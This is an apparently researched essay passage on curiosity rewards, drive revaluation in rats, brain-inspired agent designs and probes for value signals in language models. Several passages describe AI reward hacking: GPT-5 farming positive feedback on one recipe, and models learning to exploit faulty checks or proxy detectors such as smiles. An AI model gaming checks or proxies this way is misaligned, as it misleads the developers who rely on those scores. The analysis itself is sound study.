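Suppose the gap is 1 when the agent swims without effect and 0 when it rests. At first the average is 0, so swimming earns 1 and resting earns 0. As the agent keeps swimming, the average rises, and once it passes 0.5, resting earns more. While the agent rests, the average falls until swimming is worth trying again. The agent therefore alternates between short bursts of swimming and longer rests, as the fish do.

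The agent's internal activity also resembled that of the fish, although the team had not trained it on any brain recordings. For each neuron in a fish, the researchers looked for the most similar unit in the agent, and the match was as good as between two fish. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two patterns account for nearly all the brain activity during the task, and the agent that earned reward for prediction error predicted about 60% of the variation despite behaving quite differently. Matching the fish's behaviour is a harder test, but the researchers tested only one behaviour in one species. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a follow-up, moves on to fruit flies.

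### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Reinforcement learning on language models often settles too early on one way of answering. Developers can encourage variety by sampling less probable words, or they can add an intrinsic reward to the score for each answer:

total reward = task reward + weight × curiosity bonus

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the bonuses that researchers have tried. Some reward individual words to which the model gave a low probability, and others reward whole chains of reasoning that differ from earlier attempts. One method, i-MENTOR, gives its bonus only to wrong answers, so that the model tries alternatives where its current approach fails.

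Bonuses for improbable words can also reward nonsense, because nonsense is improbable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.5 times its novelty score. An ordinary correct answer with a novelty score of 0.4 earns 1.2, while a wrong, incoherent answer with a novelty score of 3 earns 1.5 from the bonus alone. Lowering the weight on novelty fixes this example but also weakens the incentive to explore. Yang and colleagues found no study that compared the methods on the same tests.

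Some researchers do the opposite and reward confidence. A method called INTUITOR rewards a model only for its certainty about its own answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that confidence may be a more natural guide than novelty for a model already trained on so much text. Rewarding confidence may be useful for training, but a model rewarded only for certainty has no incentive to seek information it lacks.

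Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, gave no reward during the first stage of training. They took the idea from classic experiments in which rats wandered through a maze without food. When the experimenters later added food, the rats quickly did well, so they must have learned the layout without a reward. Xiong's team had small language models produce several answers to each mathematics problem, then adjusted the weights to make all the answers more likely, whether right or wrong. In the second stage, they rewarded correct answers as usual.

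The first stage alone raised the average score on six mathematics tests by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the model. After the second stage, the models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models trained with reward throughout. Results on individual tests were mixed, and one model scored 6.7 points lower on one of them.

The benefit over ordinary training is small and may be partly luck. About four-fifths of the 3.1-point gain came from three more correct answers on the AIME competition, which has 30 questions, and two more on the AMC, which has 40. Xiong and colleagues also report the best average each model reached, which favours lucky results. The two-stage models probably trained for longer too, since each stage seems to have lasted 500 steps.

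"Exploration" is also a poor description of this training. The rats saw new parts of the maze, but a model that rereads its own answers to mathematics problems receives no new information. The training makes its usual answers more likely. That can help if those answers are already better than chance, and Xiong and colleagues' proof assumes something close to this, that the model already gives relatively more weight to the more useful words. One model's score on simple word problems jumped from 23.0 to 64.4 without reward. Such a large jump suggests that it was learning to apply existing abilities more consistently.

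### Whether language-model agents investigate

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that today's language-model agents explore at random and don't investigate. A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so asking for more varied answers, searching through several lines of reasoning or adding documents to the prompt changes its outputs but not the function that produces them. One of the paper's authors, Jürgen Schmidhuber, proposed rewards for prediction error and learning progress in the early 1990s.

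They set out four requirements for a curious agent. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, which rules out bonuses based only on how unusual its own words are. Its predictions must improve because of what it observes during the task. It must choose actions partly for what it expects to learn from them. The improvement must outlast the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. A fifth requirement, that the agent decide for itself what is worth investigating, applies only to open-ended curiosity.

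An agent studying a new material could think up many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes. Amayuelas and colleagues would call that random exploration. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment for which the predictions differ most, and use the result to revise its hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

They find that many well-known systems fall short of this standard. Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of skills, keeps what it learns but doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions. The AI Scientist generates its own hypotheses, but people supply the problem and the measure of success. A few systems do better. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works, looks for results they predict badly, and revises the hypotheses. AutoDiscovery records how likely a language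 model rates a hypothesis before and after testing it on real data, and searches where the rating changes most. It comes closest to choosing its own questions, though people still supply the data.

Two of the three objections Amayuelas and colleagues answer are that agents already interact with the world and that reinforcement learning changes their weights. They reply to the first that acting and observing are not enough if the agent's predictions don't improve, and cite a study by Leon Engländer and others in which agents discovered useful information and then failed to act on it. Their reply to the second is that reinforcement learning usually happens before anyone uses the agent, so it can't help the agent revise a prediction about something it saw a minute ago.

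The objection from in-context learning is harder to answer. Language models can learn a pattern from their input without any change to their weights, so their predictions about a task can improve as they work on it. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that this may satisfy their first two requirements. Their argument then depends on whether agents act in order to learn and whether they keep what they learn.

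This concession greatly weakens the point about fixed weights. It is also debatable whether lasting memory belongs in the definition of curiosity, though it makes curiosity more useful. A person with severe amnesia can be curious about what is in the next room, even if they will forget it within the hour. In any case, an agent that writes its findings to a file and reads them later could meet the memory requirement, since Amayuelas and colleagues allow the improvement to be stored outside the model.

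A better question is whether agents act in order to learn. A coding agent that prints a variable to find a bug is choosing an informative action, but it may do so only because fixing the bug earns reward. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing this by offering the agent actions that are about equally useful for the task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. If the agent has an intrinsic reward, removing that reward should remove the preference. They accept that researchers who can't inspect how an agent works, and haven't yet run such a test, should conclude that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated, not that the agent lacks it.

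Elmoznino and colleagues looked at whether in-context learning could at least supply the reward. They trained a predictor, froze it, and rewarded a second network for collecting observations that improved the predictor's later guesses. They scored each observation by comparing how well the predictor did with the observation visible and with it hidden.

They prove that no practical reward of this kind can measure information gain exactly in every environment where actions change the agent's situation. Suppose an agent walks through a building it already knows. Seeing that it is in the kitchen helps it predict that it will see the hall next, so it earns a reward even though it has learned nothing about the building. The measure works much better when each experiment starts afresh, as in the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the answer to a guess depends only on the guess and the secret code.

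In ordinary Mastermind, rewarding prediction error worked nearly as well as training directly on the task. When the researchers made one colour give random feedback, the network rewarded for prediction error did worse than random guessing, while the networks rewarded for improved predictions still did well. In-context learning can therefore support curiosity in some settings. But Elmoznino's team used small predictors trained for each game. A curious agent must judge its own uncertainty to know where it has something to learn, and the team warns that large language models are often poor at this.

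### What people and models choose to learn

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested what models do when nobody tells them what to learn. They compared five models with 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the recipe was right. Afterwards, players took a surprise test on all six. The people earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort they made to learn them was largely for its own sake.

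The table gives averages. Variety measures how evenly a player spread their choices, from 0 if they chose only one potion to about 1.79 if they chose all six equally often.

| Player | Repeated the last potion | Variety | Correct while playing | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
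| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Most of its attempts succeeded, but it learned little else. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Molinaro and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, because the model collected positive feedback without learning the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept choosing the first potion on the list and failing to make it.

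An agent rewarded for learning progress would have done neither, because it makes no progress on a recipe it has already solved or on one it never gets closer to solving, just as it makes none by watching the static on the screen. People moved between potions, gradually learned them, and then often went through all six in a regular order, as if practising. In an earlier paper on the same people, Molinaro and others concluded that learning progress drove their choices.

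These results may understate what AI models can do. Molinaro's team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all five models are well behind the best of late 2026. But telling GPT-5 to think step by step raised its test score only to 32%, and it repeated potions even more often. Asking it to act like a human participant made almost no difference. Wording mattered more for Claude. When the team replaced potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's success while playing rose from 7% to 45%, so its score in the potion game is a poor measure of what it can do.

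Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It repeated potions about as often as people did, sometimes practised them in cycles and learned nearly every recipe. A language model can therefore choose what to learn in a fairly human way without an added curiosity reward for this game. The choices alone don't show whether Gemini valued learning for its own sake or inferred from the instructions that a good apprentice would know every potion.

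## Connecting fixed drives to a learned world model

A curiosity reward can work with any world model because it depends on how an agent's predictions change, whatever those predictions are about. Most other drives concern specific things, such as food. Hunger can make a person walk to a particular bakery, even though the genes that built the person's hunger circuits contain no information about bakeries.

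A genome can connect a drive to a taste receptor because it also specifies the receptor, but it can't connect a drive to the brain cells that will represent a particular bakery, because experience determines which cells those are. Someone who writes a reward for an artificial agent before the agent has learned anything faces the same problem. Animals have clearly solved it, and an experiment with salt shows how quickly a drive can change the value an animal places on something it has learned about.

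### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. One lever appeared just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats couldn't change what they got. They nibbled the sugar lever, ignored the third one and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

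After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day the levers came out without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They showed no new interest in the other two levers. They didn't taste the salty water in their new state until later that day, and they mostly responded by licking their lips. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

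This immediate change is called revaluation, and stored values alone can't produce it. Suppose the salty water is worth −1 to a rat with enough salt and +1 to a rat short of salt, and the learning rate is 0.5. After 50 pairings, the lever's stored value is very close to −1. It is still −1 the morning after the injection, because nothing has happened to correct it. The first taste would produce an error of 1 − (−1) = 2 and raise the value to 0, and the second would raise it to 0.5. A rat that relied on stored values would need two tastes before it approached the lever, but the real rats approached it without any.

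One could try adjusting the stored value to suit the body's state. The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the animal's present condition, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. For a cue that comes right before its reward, it amounts to

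adjusted value = stored value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the body's state and equals 1 when that state is the same as in training. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, so a lever's value doesn't change. If κ rises to 20, its logarithm is about 3, and a lever worth −1 becomes worth about 2.

But the same κ would raise the third lever's value from 0 to 3, and the rats kept ignoring that lever. The adjustment has to apply only to the lever that predicts salt, so the rats must have learned that salt was coming as well as how bad it was. Dayan and Berridge draw this conclusion in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014), and accept that the formula describes the change in value without explaining how a brain computes it.

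### What planning adds, and what it leaves out

An agent with a world model can predict the outcomes of its actions and judge them. This is slow, since three choices at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible futures. A stored value is available immediately but may be out of date. Dayan and Berridge describe the common view that brains use both methods, relying more on planning at first and more on stored values after long practice. That would explain why highly trained animals sometimes keep working for a food that has become worthless to them.

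Planning doesn't fully explain the salt rats' behavior either. A world model could predict that salt would follow the lever, but the rats had only bad memories of that taste, so a planner that used the remembered value of salt would still have avoided the lever. The rats' brains must have calculated the value of salt from their bodies' current need for it.

The homeostatic formula would make the same squirt of salt good for a rat that lacks salt and bad for a rat that has enough, just as it rewards a hungry agent for a meal and penalises a nearly full one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses such a drive function to model how a need for sodium changes the response to its taste. The lever test involved no taste, so a learned prediction of salt must have taken its place.

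That prediction may be quite simple. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which animals still revalued salt after surgeons had removed their neocortex, the part of the cortex that does most of the brain's complicated modelling. Perhaps the lever just reminds the animal of the taste that used to follow it, without any search through possible futures.

Dopamine's contribution is less clear. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found more activity in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons when the animals were short of salt and saw the lever. Dayan and Berridge note that the shortage alone had no significant effect there. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the appetite for salt. The two results are compatible if dopamine affects how strongly a cue attracts the animal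 but not the appetite itself.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a general account of how inherited drives affect learned concepts. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into two subsystems, one that learns from scratch and one that does not. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that evolution specified.

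Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own senses. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a bird. The genome can build a crude detector for such shapes in the brainstem and connect it to the circuit for running away. The genome couldn't use the visual cortex for this, because no particular cell there detects birds until the mouse has learned to see.

Zatorre separates perceiving from valuing, whereas Byrnes separates what an animal learns from what it inherits. Zatorre counts the striatum as part of the reward system, but Byrnes assigns it to the learning subsystem because it learns the values it computes. On Byrnes's account, valuation needs both subsystems.

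What connects them is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors, located mostly in the striatum and nearby areas. Each one learns to forecast a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to salivate. There may be hundreds. The most important one forecasts valence, a general signal of whether the current thought is good or bad. Byrnes explains the process with his wish for another slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake:

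1. His cortex builds a world model by predicting what his senses will report. In time, some pattern of activity in it comes to represent eating this cake.
2. At the first bite, taste signals go to both the cortex and the brainstem. Inherited circuits in the brainstem respond to the taste by triggering salivation, other bodily reactions and positive valence.
3. The predictors had forecast a milder response. The real one serves as the correct answer, and they adjust to give more weight to the cortical cells that were active at the time.
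4. Later, the thought of the cake activates some of the same cells, so the predictors forecast sweetness, salivation and positive valence.
5. The steering subsystem receives these forecasts, combines them with the state of the body and sends back a valence. A thought with positive valence tends to persist and lead to action, and one with negative valence gives way to another.

A predictor of salivation with two inputs, one active for cake and one for forks, illustrates the third step. Each active input's weight changes by 0.3 times the prediction error. A bite of cake from a fork brings a response of 1 when the prediction was 0, so both weights rise to 0.3. A bite of salad from the same fork brings a response of 0 when the prediction was 0.3, so the fork's weight falls by 0.09 to 0.21. After many meals of both kinds, the weight for cake approaches 1 and the weight for forks approaches 0.

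The brainstem doesn't need a concept of cake, because it responds only to the forecasts. It can respond differently to the same forecast of eating when the body's state changes. For example, someone who feels sick will find the thought of cake unpleasant even though they still expect it to be sweet.

Byrnes explains the salt experiment this way in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The lever made one of the predictors forecast salt both before and after the injection. The injection changed the response of the steering subsystem, which has an inherited rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. Byrnes therefore objects when Dayan and Berridge call the result "model-based", because an inherited rule is not a learned model of the world. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters to engineers because an agent could learn the forecast, while they would have to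 write the rule themselves.

### Rats that had to taste first

In another well-known experiment, rats failed to revalue sugar water when they became thirsty. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water would quench their thirst. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

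Byrnes thinks the difference comes mostly from how far off the outcome is. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. A rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a tray and open its flap. He proposes that predictors of specific bodily events predict only a few seconds ahead, while the valence predictor looks much further ahead. But the valence predictor learns from past experience, so a new need affects a distant plan only once the animal has met that need.

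A detail in Balleine's earlier work supports this. Some rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were later tested when full. They kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap to the food tray. The food was worth less when it was close, but the first step towards it had kept its old value. The smell of food at the tray might have caused the difference, although a later study that varied the distance more carefully found the same pattern.

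Something similar happened to Dickinson on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he cheerfully set out to find more watermelon, felt nauseous only when he saw the stalls, and gagged when he tasted it. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes accepts that some human predictors respond to more than this story suggests, since after such a morning even the thought of watermelon would cause nausea.

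There are at least two other explanations. Dayan and Berridge describe a proposal that the planning system computes the new value, but with uncertainty, so the stored value is used until a taste resolves that uncertainty. The salt rats may also have had relevant experience. Byrnes points out that they had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food, though he doubts that this explains the result. The worry is reasonable because rats don't need to taste very dilute sugar water first, presumably because it resembles the plain water they have often drunk when thirsty.

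Researchers could test Byrnes's explanation by leaving a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt. If he is right, revaluation should weaken as the gap grows. The researchers would have to check that the rats still avoided the lever in training, since animals also learn less when the squirt is delayed.

### Evidence from cell types

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that the division into learning and steering subsystems explains a surprising finding from recent atlases of the mouse brain. The atlases, which sort neurons into thousands of types by which genes are active in them, show the greatest diversity in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but they repeat much the same types.

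Chen and Macosko attribute this to what each part does. A learning region can improve by adding copies of the same unit, much as engineers improve a neural network by making it larger. That would help explain how the human cortex could double relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years. A region of inherited circuits, however, needs new parts for each new job. Swallowing alone, for example, requires moving dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway.

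The atlases are good evidence that evolution specified the deep regions in more detail, but weaker evidence that these regions train the rest of the brain. A brainstem that controlled swallowing and breathing would need many cell types even if it sent no reward signals. The stimulation experiments that Chen and Macosko cite are more relevant. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea, so at least some of the varied cell types are involved in drives. However, their paper isn't independent support for Byrnes, since they credit him with inspiring the concept.

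Other evidence comes from animals whose rewards depend on something they have learned. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of young songbirds, which memorise an adult's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, as one would expect if brains train many predictors separately, though this doesn't show what each one predicts.

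### How clean the division is

The scheme resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which a rational new brain sits on top of an emotional one and a reptilian one, but Byrnes and Chen and Macosko argue that both of their subsystems are ancient. The earliest vertebrates had simple versions of each, and even fruit flies seem to have both. On this view, the steering subsystem is also the source of curiosity and compassion, as well as base urges.

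A more serious difficulty is that the steering subsystem changes during life. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of its drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program whose code stays the same. The comparison seems fair for a drive that gets stronger at puberty. But if researchers found hypothalamic circuits that learned new associations as freely as the cortex does, it would be much harder to say which part was training the other.

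Others doubt that people plan the way Byrnes describes. *social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ordering a cake is a socially learned association with thinking about food, not a plan derived from a world model. That may well be true of familiar errands, and Byrnes himself says that actions people repeat often enough can acquire a value of their own. But social learning doesn't explain the behavior of the salt rats, which had no one to copy and had learned only to avoid the lever. Still, nibbling a lever doesn't take a long plan, so the experiment can't settle how people make long plans.

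The largest gap is in the details of how this kind of revaluation works. Dayan and Berridge wrote in 2014 that no one had a complete algorithm for it. Byrnes's account provides much of the outline, but Asterisk, which is sympathetic to it, describes it as far from validated and not fully worked out, either as biology or as an algorithm.

### LeCun's architecture

The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a similar arrangement for machines in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent has a learned world model and two modules that judge the states it predicts. They calculate costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep them low. The intrinsic cost is fixed by the designer and measures immediate discomfort, such as pain or hunger. The critic is trainable and learns from memory to predict later intrinsic costs:

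cost of a predicted state = intrinsic cost + critic's forecast of later cost

Suppose a robot can start work now or recharge first. Its world model predicts that starting now will leave it with a nearly empty battery, which has an intrinsic cost of 1 and a forecast later cost of 8. Recharging has an intrinsic cost of 2 because of the delay, and a forecast later cost of 1. The robot recharges because the total cost is 3, compared with 9 for starting now. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost function fixed so that learning can't change the agent's ultimate goals.

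Such an agent could pass the salt test if its intrinsic cost depended on its current need. It would predict salt, and the fixed module would score that prediction according to the new need. But its critic would have learned from past experience, so its estimates could stay wrong until it had new experience. The agent might therefore revalue outcomes within its planning range but not those beyond it, like the rats that kept pressing the lever but left the flap closed.

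Engineers have made more progress on the world model than on the fixed drives. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and LeCun helped to develop, learned from over a million hours of video to predict abstract descriptions of the missing parts of a scene, rather than their individual pixels. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could predict the effects of a robot arm's movements well enough for the arm to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere. People set each task by giving the model a picture of the result they wanted, and it chose the actions whose predicted outcome best matched the picture.

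This shows that planning with a learned world model can work on a real robot. But the cost function measured only the distance from a picture that a person supplied. V-JEPA 2 has no lasting drives and no critic, so it doesn't test whether a fixed cost can be connected to learned concepts. A designer can easily base a fixed cost on a battery gauge. A cost that responds to a person in pain would have to detect that situation in the agent's learned representation of the world, which doesn't exist yet when the designer writes the cost.

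### A detector for human flourishing

A simple circuit can detect sugar on the tongue because sugar binds to a receptor, but no one knows how to write a detector for human flourishing. Byrnes lists several drives that a programmer might want to give an AI, including increasing a company's bank balance, predicting stock prices and doing what a human supervisor wants. He says no one knows how to write the last of these. The easiest drives to write are for things that someone already measures, such as a bank balance or a stock price, because a program can read them directly.

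In the series' conclusion, Byrnes treats how the brain learns from reward and what it finds rewarding as more or less independent questions, so better learning algorithms won't necessarily help answer the second. He hopes the brain's social drives will offer a model for it, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he describes finding code that would produce good motives towards others as an unsolved problem.

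He has also sketched a more direct method, which he calls lousy. People would watch videos and mark the moments that show human flourishing. Those marks would train a predictor, as the brainstem trains the predictor of sweetness, and the agent would get reward whenever its thoughts activated the predictor.

However, the predictor may learn to detect something other than flourishing. Suppose half the clips show flourishing, and people smile in 95% of those and in 5% of the rest. A predictor that only detected smiles would be right 95% of the time. An agent rewarded by that predictor could get just as much reward by making people smile for any reason. The predictor of sweetness has the same weakness at first, but every bite corrects it. The predictor of flourishing gets no corrections once people stop marking examples. If they continue, they will have to judge situations increasingly unlike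 any they have seen.

Engineers can train the world model first, search it for something that represents flourishing, and only then attach a drive to it. This gives them an advantage over evolution, which has no mechanism for checking, partway through a childhood, which brain cells have come to represent kindness. With a language model, engineers can use the word "flourish" itself, by asking one model to score how much another model's actions help people to flourish.

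This helps a lot with finding the concept, which a genome can't do directly. But it doesn't ensure that the model's concept matches what people mean in situations no one has described. The concept might also become active when the agent merely imagines flourishing people or sees pictures of them, and it might change as the agent keeps learning. Even the tongue's sugar detector responds to saccharin, though sugar is much easier to define than flourishing.

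## Testing whether a language model values anything

Before adding drives to a language model, an engineer would want to know whether ordinary training has already given it something similar. A trained model favours some answers over others, but this might be only because it has learned what people prefer or can predict which answer will be marked correct. A good test has to distinguish these explanations from the model valuing something itself, and few existing tests do.

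### What reward training does to a model

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question ten times and gets it right twice. An automatic check scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.2. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training compares each answer's score with this average. A correct answer is 0.8 above it and a wrong one 0.2 below it, so training makes a large adjustment to make each correct answer more likely and a small one to make each wrong answer less likely. After many rounds on many questions, the model mostly gives the kind of answer that scored well.

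The score is used only to calculate changes to the model's weights. It normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads, and there is no score once training ends. A rat tastes the sugar water that rewards it, but the model has no input that corresponds to the taste.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner concluded from this that reward can shape a model without becoming its goal. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this computation need not involve any thought of reward. For example, a robot that gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin may learn to go after rubbish whenever it sees some. It would then be pursuing clean floors, or perhaps just following a habit, and it might not seek reward even if someone explained the reward signal to it.

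The usual reply is that a capable model can learn to seek reward because doing so earns a higher score in training. Developers train a model on many tasks, each with its own check, and some checks are faulty. Suppose 95 out of 100 checks accept exactly what the developer wanted, while the other five reject good answers and accept a shortcut. A model that always does what the developer wanted scores 95, but one that works out what each check will accept scores 100, so training favours the second model. That model needs some idea of how developers score answers, which it can get from its training text.

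Turner's argument is about what reward does by default, so it does not rule this out. The two sides disagree mainly about what a trained model would value. A model that pursued high scores would still be pursuing something, so neither side's argument shows whether a given model values anything. Researchers have to examine the model to find out.

### Units that predict a correct answer

An agent that pursues a goal over many steps would benefit from a running estimate of how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such estimates in several small language models. These models pass text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often thousands long. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron, though "unit" is less misleading.

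They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read one layer and estimate the value of the model's situation, which they define as

value = chance that the model will finish with a correct answer

The researchers trained the probe using temporal-difference errors. They then removed units from its input, starting with those it relied on least, and found that it predicted about as well from fewer than 1% of the units as from all of them. They named the remaining units value neurons.

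Before the model had written anything, the probe could partly predict which questions the model would answer correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the probe ranked them in the right order 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing the lengths of the two questions gave the right order 62% of the time, and asking the model to rate its own confidence did so only 52% of the time. When the probe read the model's state at the end of an answer instead, its score was mostly above 80%.

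The team tested whether the model uses these value neurons by silencing them, which means setting their output to zero. They silenced the top 1% in one early layer at a time and gave the model a standard mathematics test, on which it normally scored 75.2%. It scored 37.0%, 13.6%, 29.4% and 1.2% with the value neurons silenced in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, an average of 20.3%. Silencing the same number of random neurons gave an average of 74.6%. Silencing neurons that a similar probe had selected for predicting the next word made no difference, and silencing neurons that scored highly on Wanda, an established measure of importance, lowered the average only to 65.8%.

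They then compared reasoning with recalling facts, silencing value neurons in layer 2 only.

| Test | What it measures | Intact model | Value neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the units may be specific to reward, since silencing them harmed reasoning and largely spared recall. But the length of the answers could also explain this. A mathematics solution takes many steps, while recalling a fact may take only one. If the damage spoiled one step in fifty, it would ruin 2% of one-step answers but about 64% of fifty-step solutions. A model that scores 1.2% has probably lost the ability to write a coherent solution, not just its estimate of how well it is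 doing.

The researchers call these experiments preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with those whose output is unusually large, which a model may need for many purposes. They did test several kinds of outlier in layer 2, and the most harmful kind lowered the mathematics score by only 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion weights or tasks without a clear right answer. They credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with helping them understand the results better.

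Xu and colleagues found a second group of units, which they call dopamine neurons because their activity reflects changes in the chance of success. To measure these changes, they split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution many times from the end of each paragraph. If 40% of attempts starting just before a paragraph succeeded and 90% of those starting just after it did, the paragraph had a temporal-difference error of about +0.5. In one example, a unit's activity peaked when the model found the key step in a problem, and in another it dipped when the model made a mistake.

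However, the predicted errors matched the actual errors only loosely. In one model, the correlation between them averaged just 0.28 across its layers, even after the researchers excluded every paragraph that changed the chance of success by 0.3 or less. Still, when the probe chose among four possible next paragraphs at each step, three models averaged 72.3% on the mathematics test, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

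Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created most of this. The team compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Of the units in the top 1% at either stage, about 30% were in the top 1% at both, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance. Learning to predict text had apparently already enabled the model to track, to some extent, whether a solution was going well.

The main difficulty is that "value" in this work means the chance of a correct answer, and a system can estimate that chance without caring about the outcome, as a bookmaker can with a horse race. The result of the silencing experiment also differed from the human cases. People with musical anhedonia can still follow a melody, but silencing the model's value neurons left it unable to do the mathematics. This suggests that the neurons are part of what the model knows about solving problems.

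Rats without dopamine also stop performing, even though they can still eat. To tell whether the damaged model has lost an ability or a drive, researchers could show it several finished solutions and ask which is correct. If it could still pick the correct one, lost ability would be a less likely explanation.

### Confidence and desire

Models can also track rewards that appear in their prompts. In 2025, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple reward-learning tasks and found internal representations that closely matched temporal-difference errors. This shows that the model can do the calculation, but not that the rewards mattered to it, just as someone reading about a tennis match can keep track of the score without supporting either player.

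Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, came closer to separating the two. They built their measure from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets only +1 or −1 as feedback. They compared the activity of the model Qwen3-8B on the words before and after the dash in the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule. The average difference gives a direction in the model's activity, which they call the value axis.

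The axis also works outside the game. The model's activity was higher on the axis for correct code than for code with errors, and it dropped just before the model changed course while solving a mathematics problem. When the researchers pushed the activity up the axis, the model expressed less self-doubt and put fewer comments in its code. When they pushed it down, the model rechecked its work more often and wrote long, rambling explanations.

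Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word scored highest of the options on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterward. The training also affected unrelated work. When asked to use their preferred words in variable names, the retrained models wrote code with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident.

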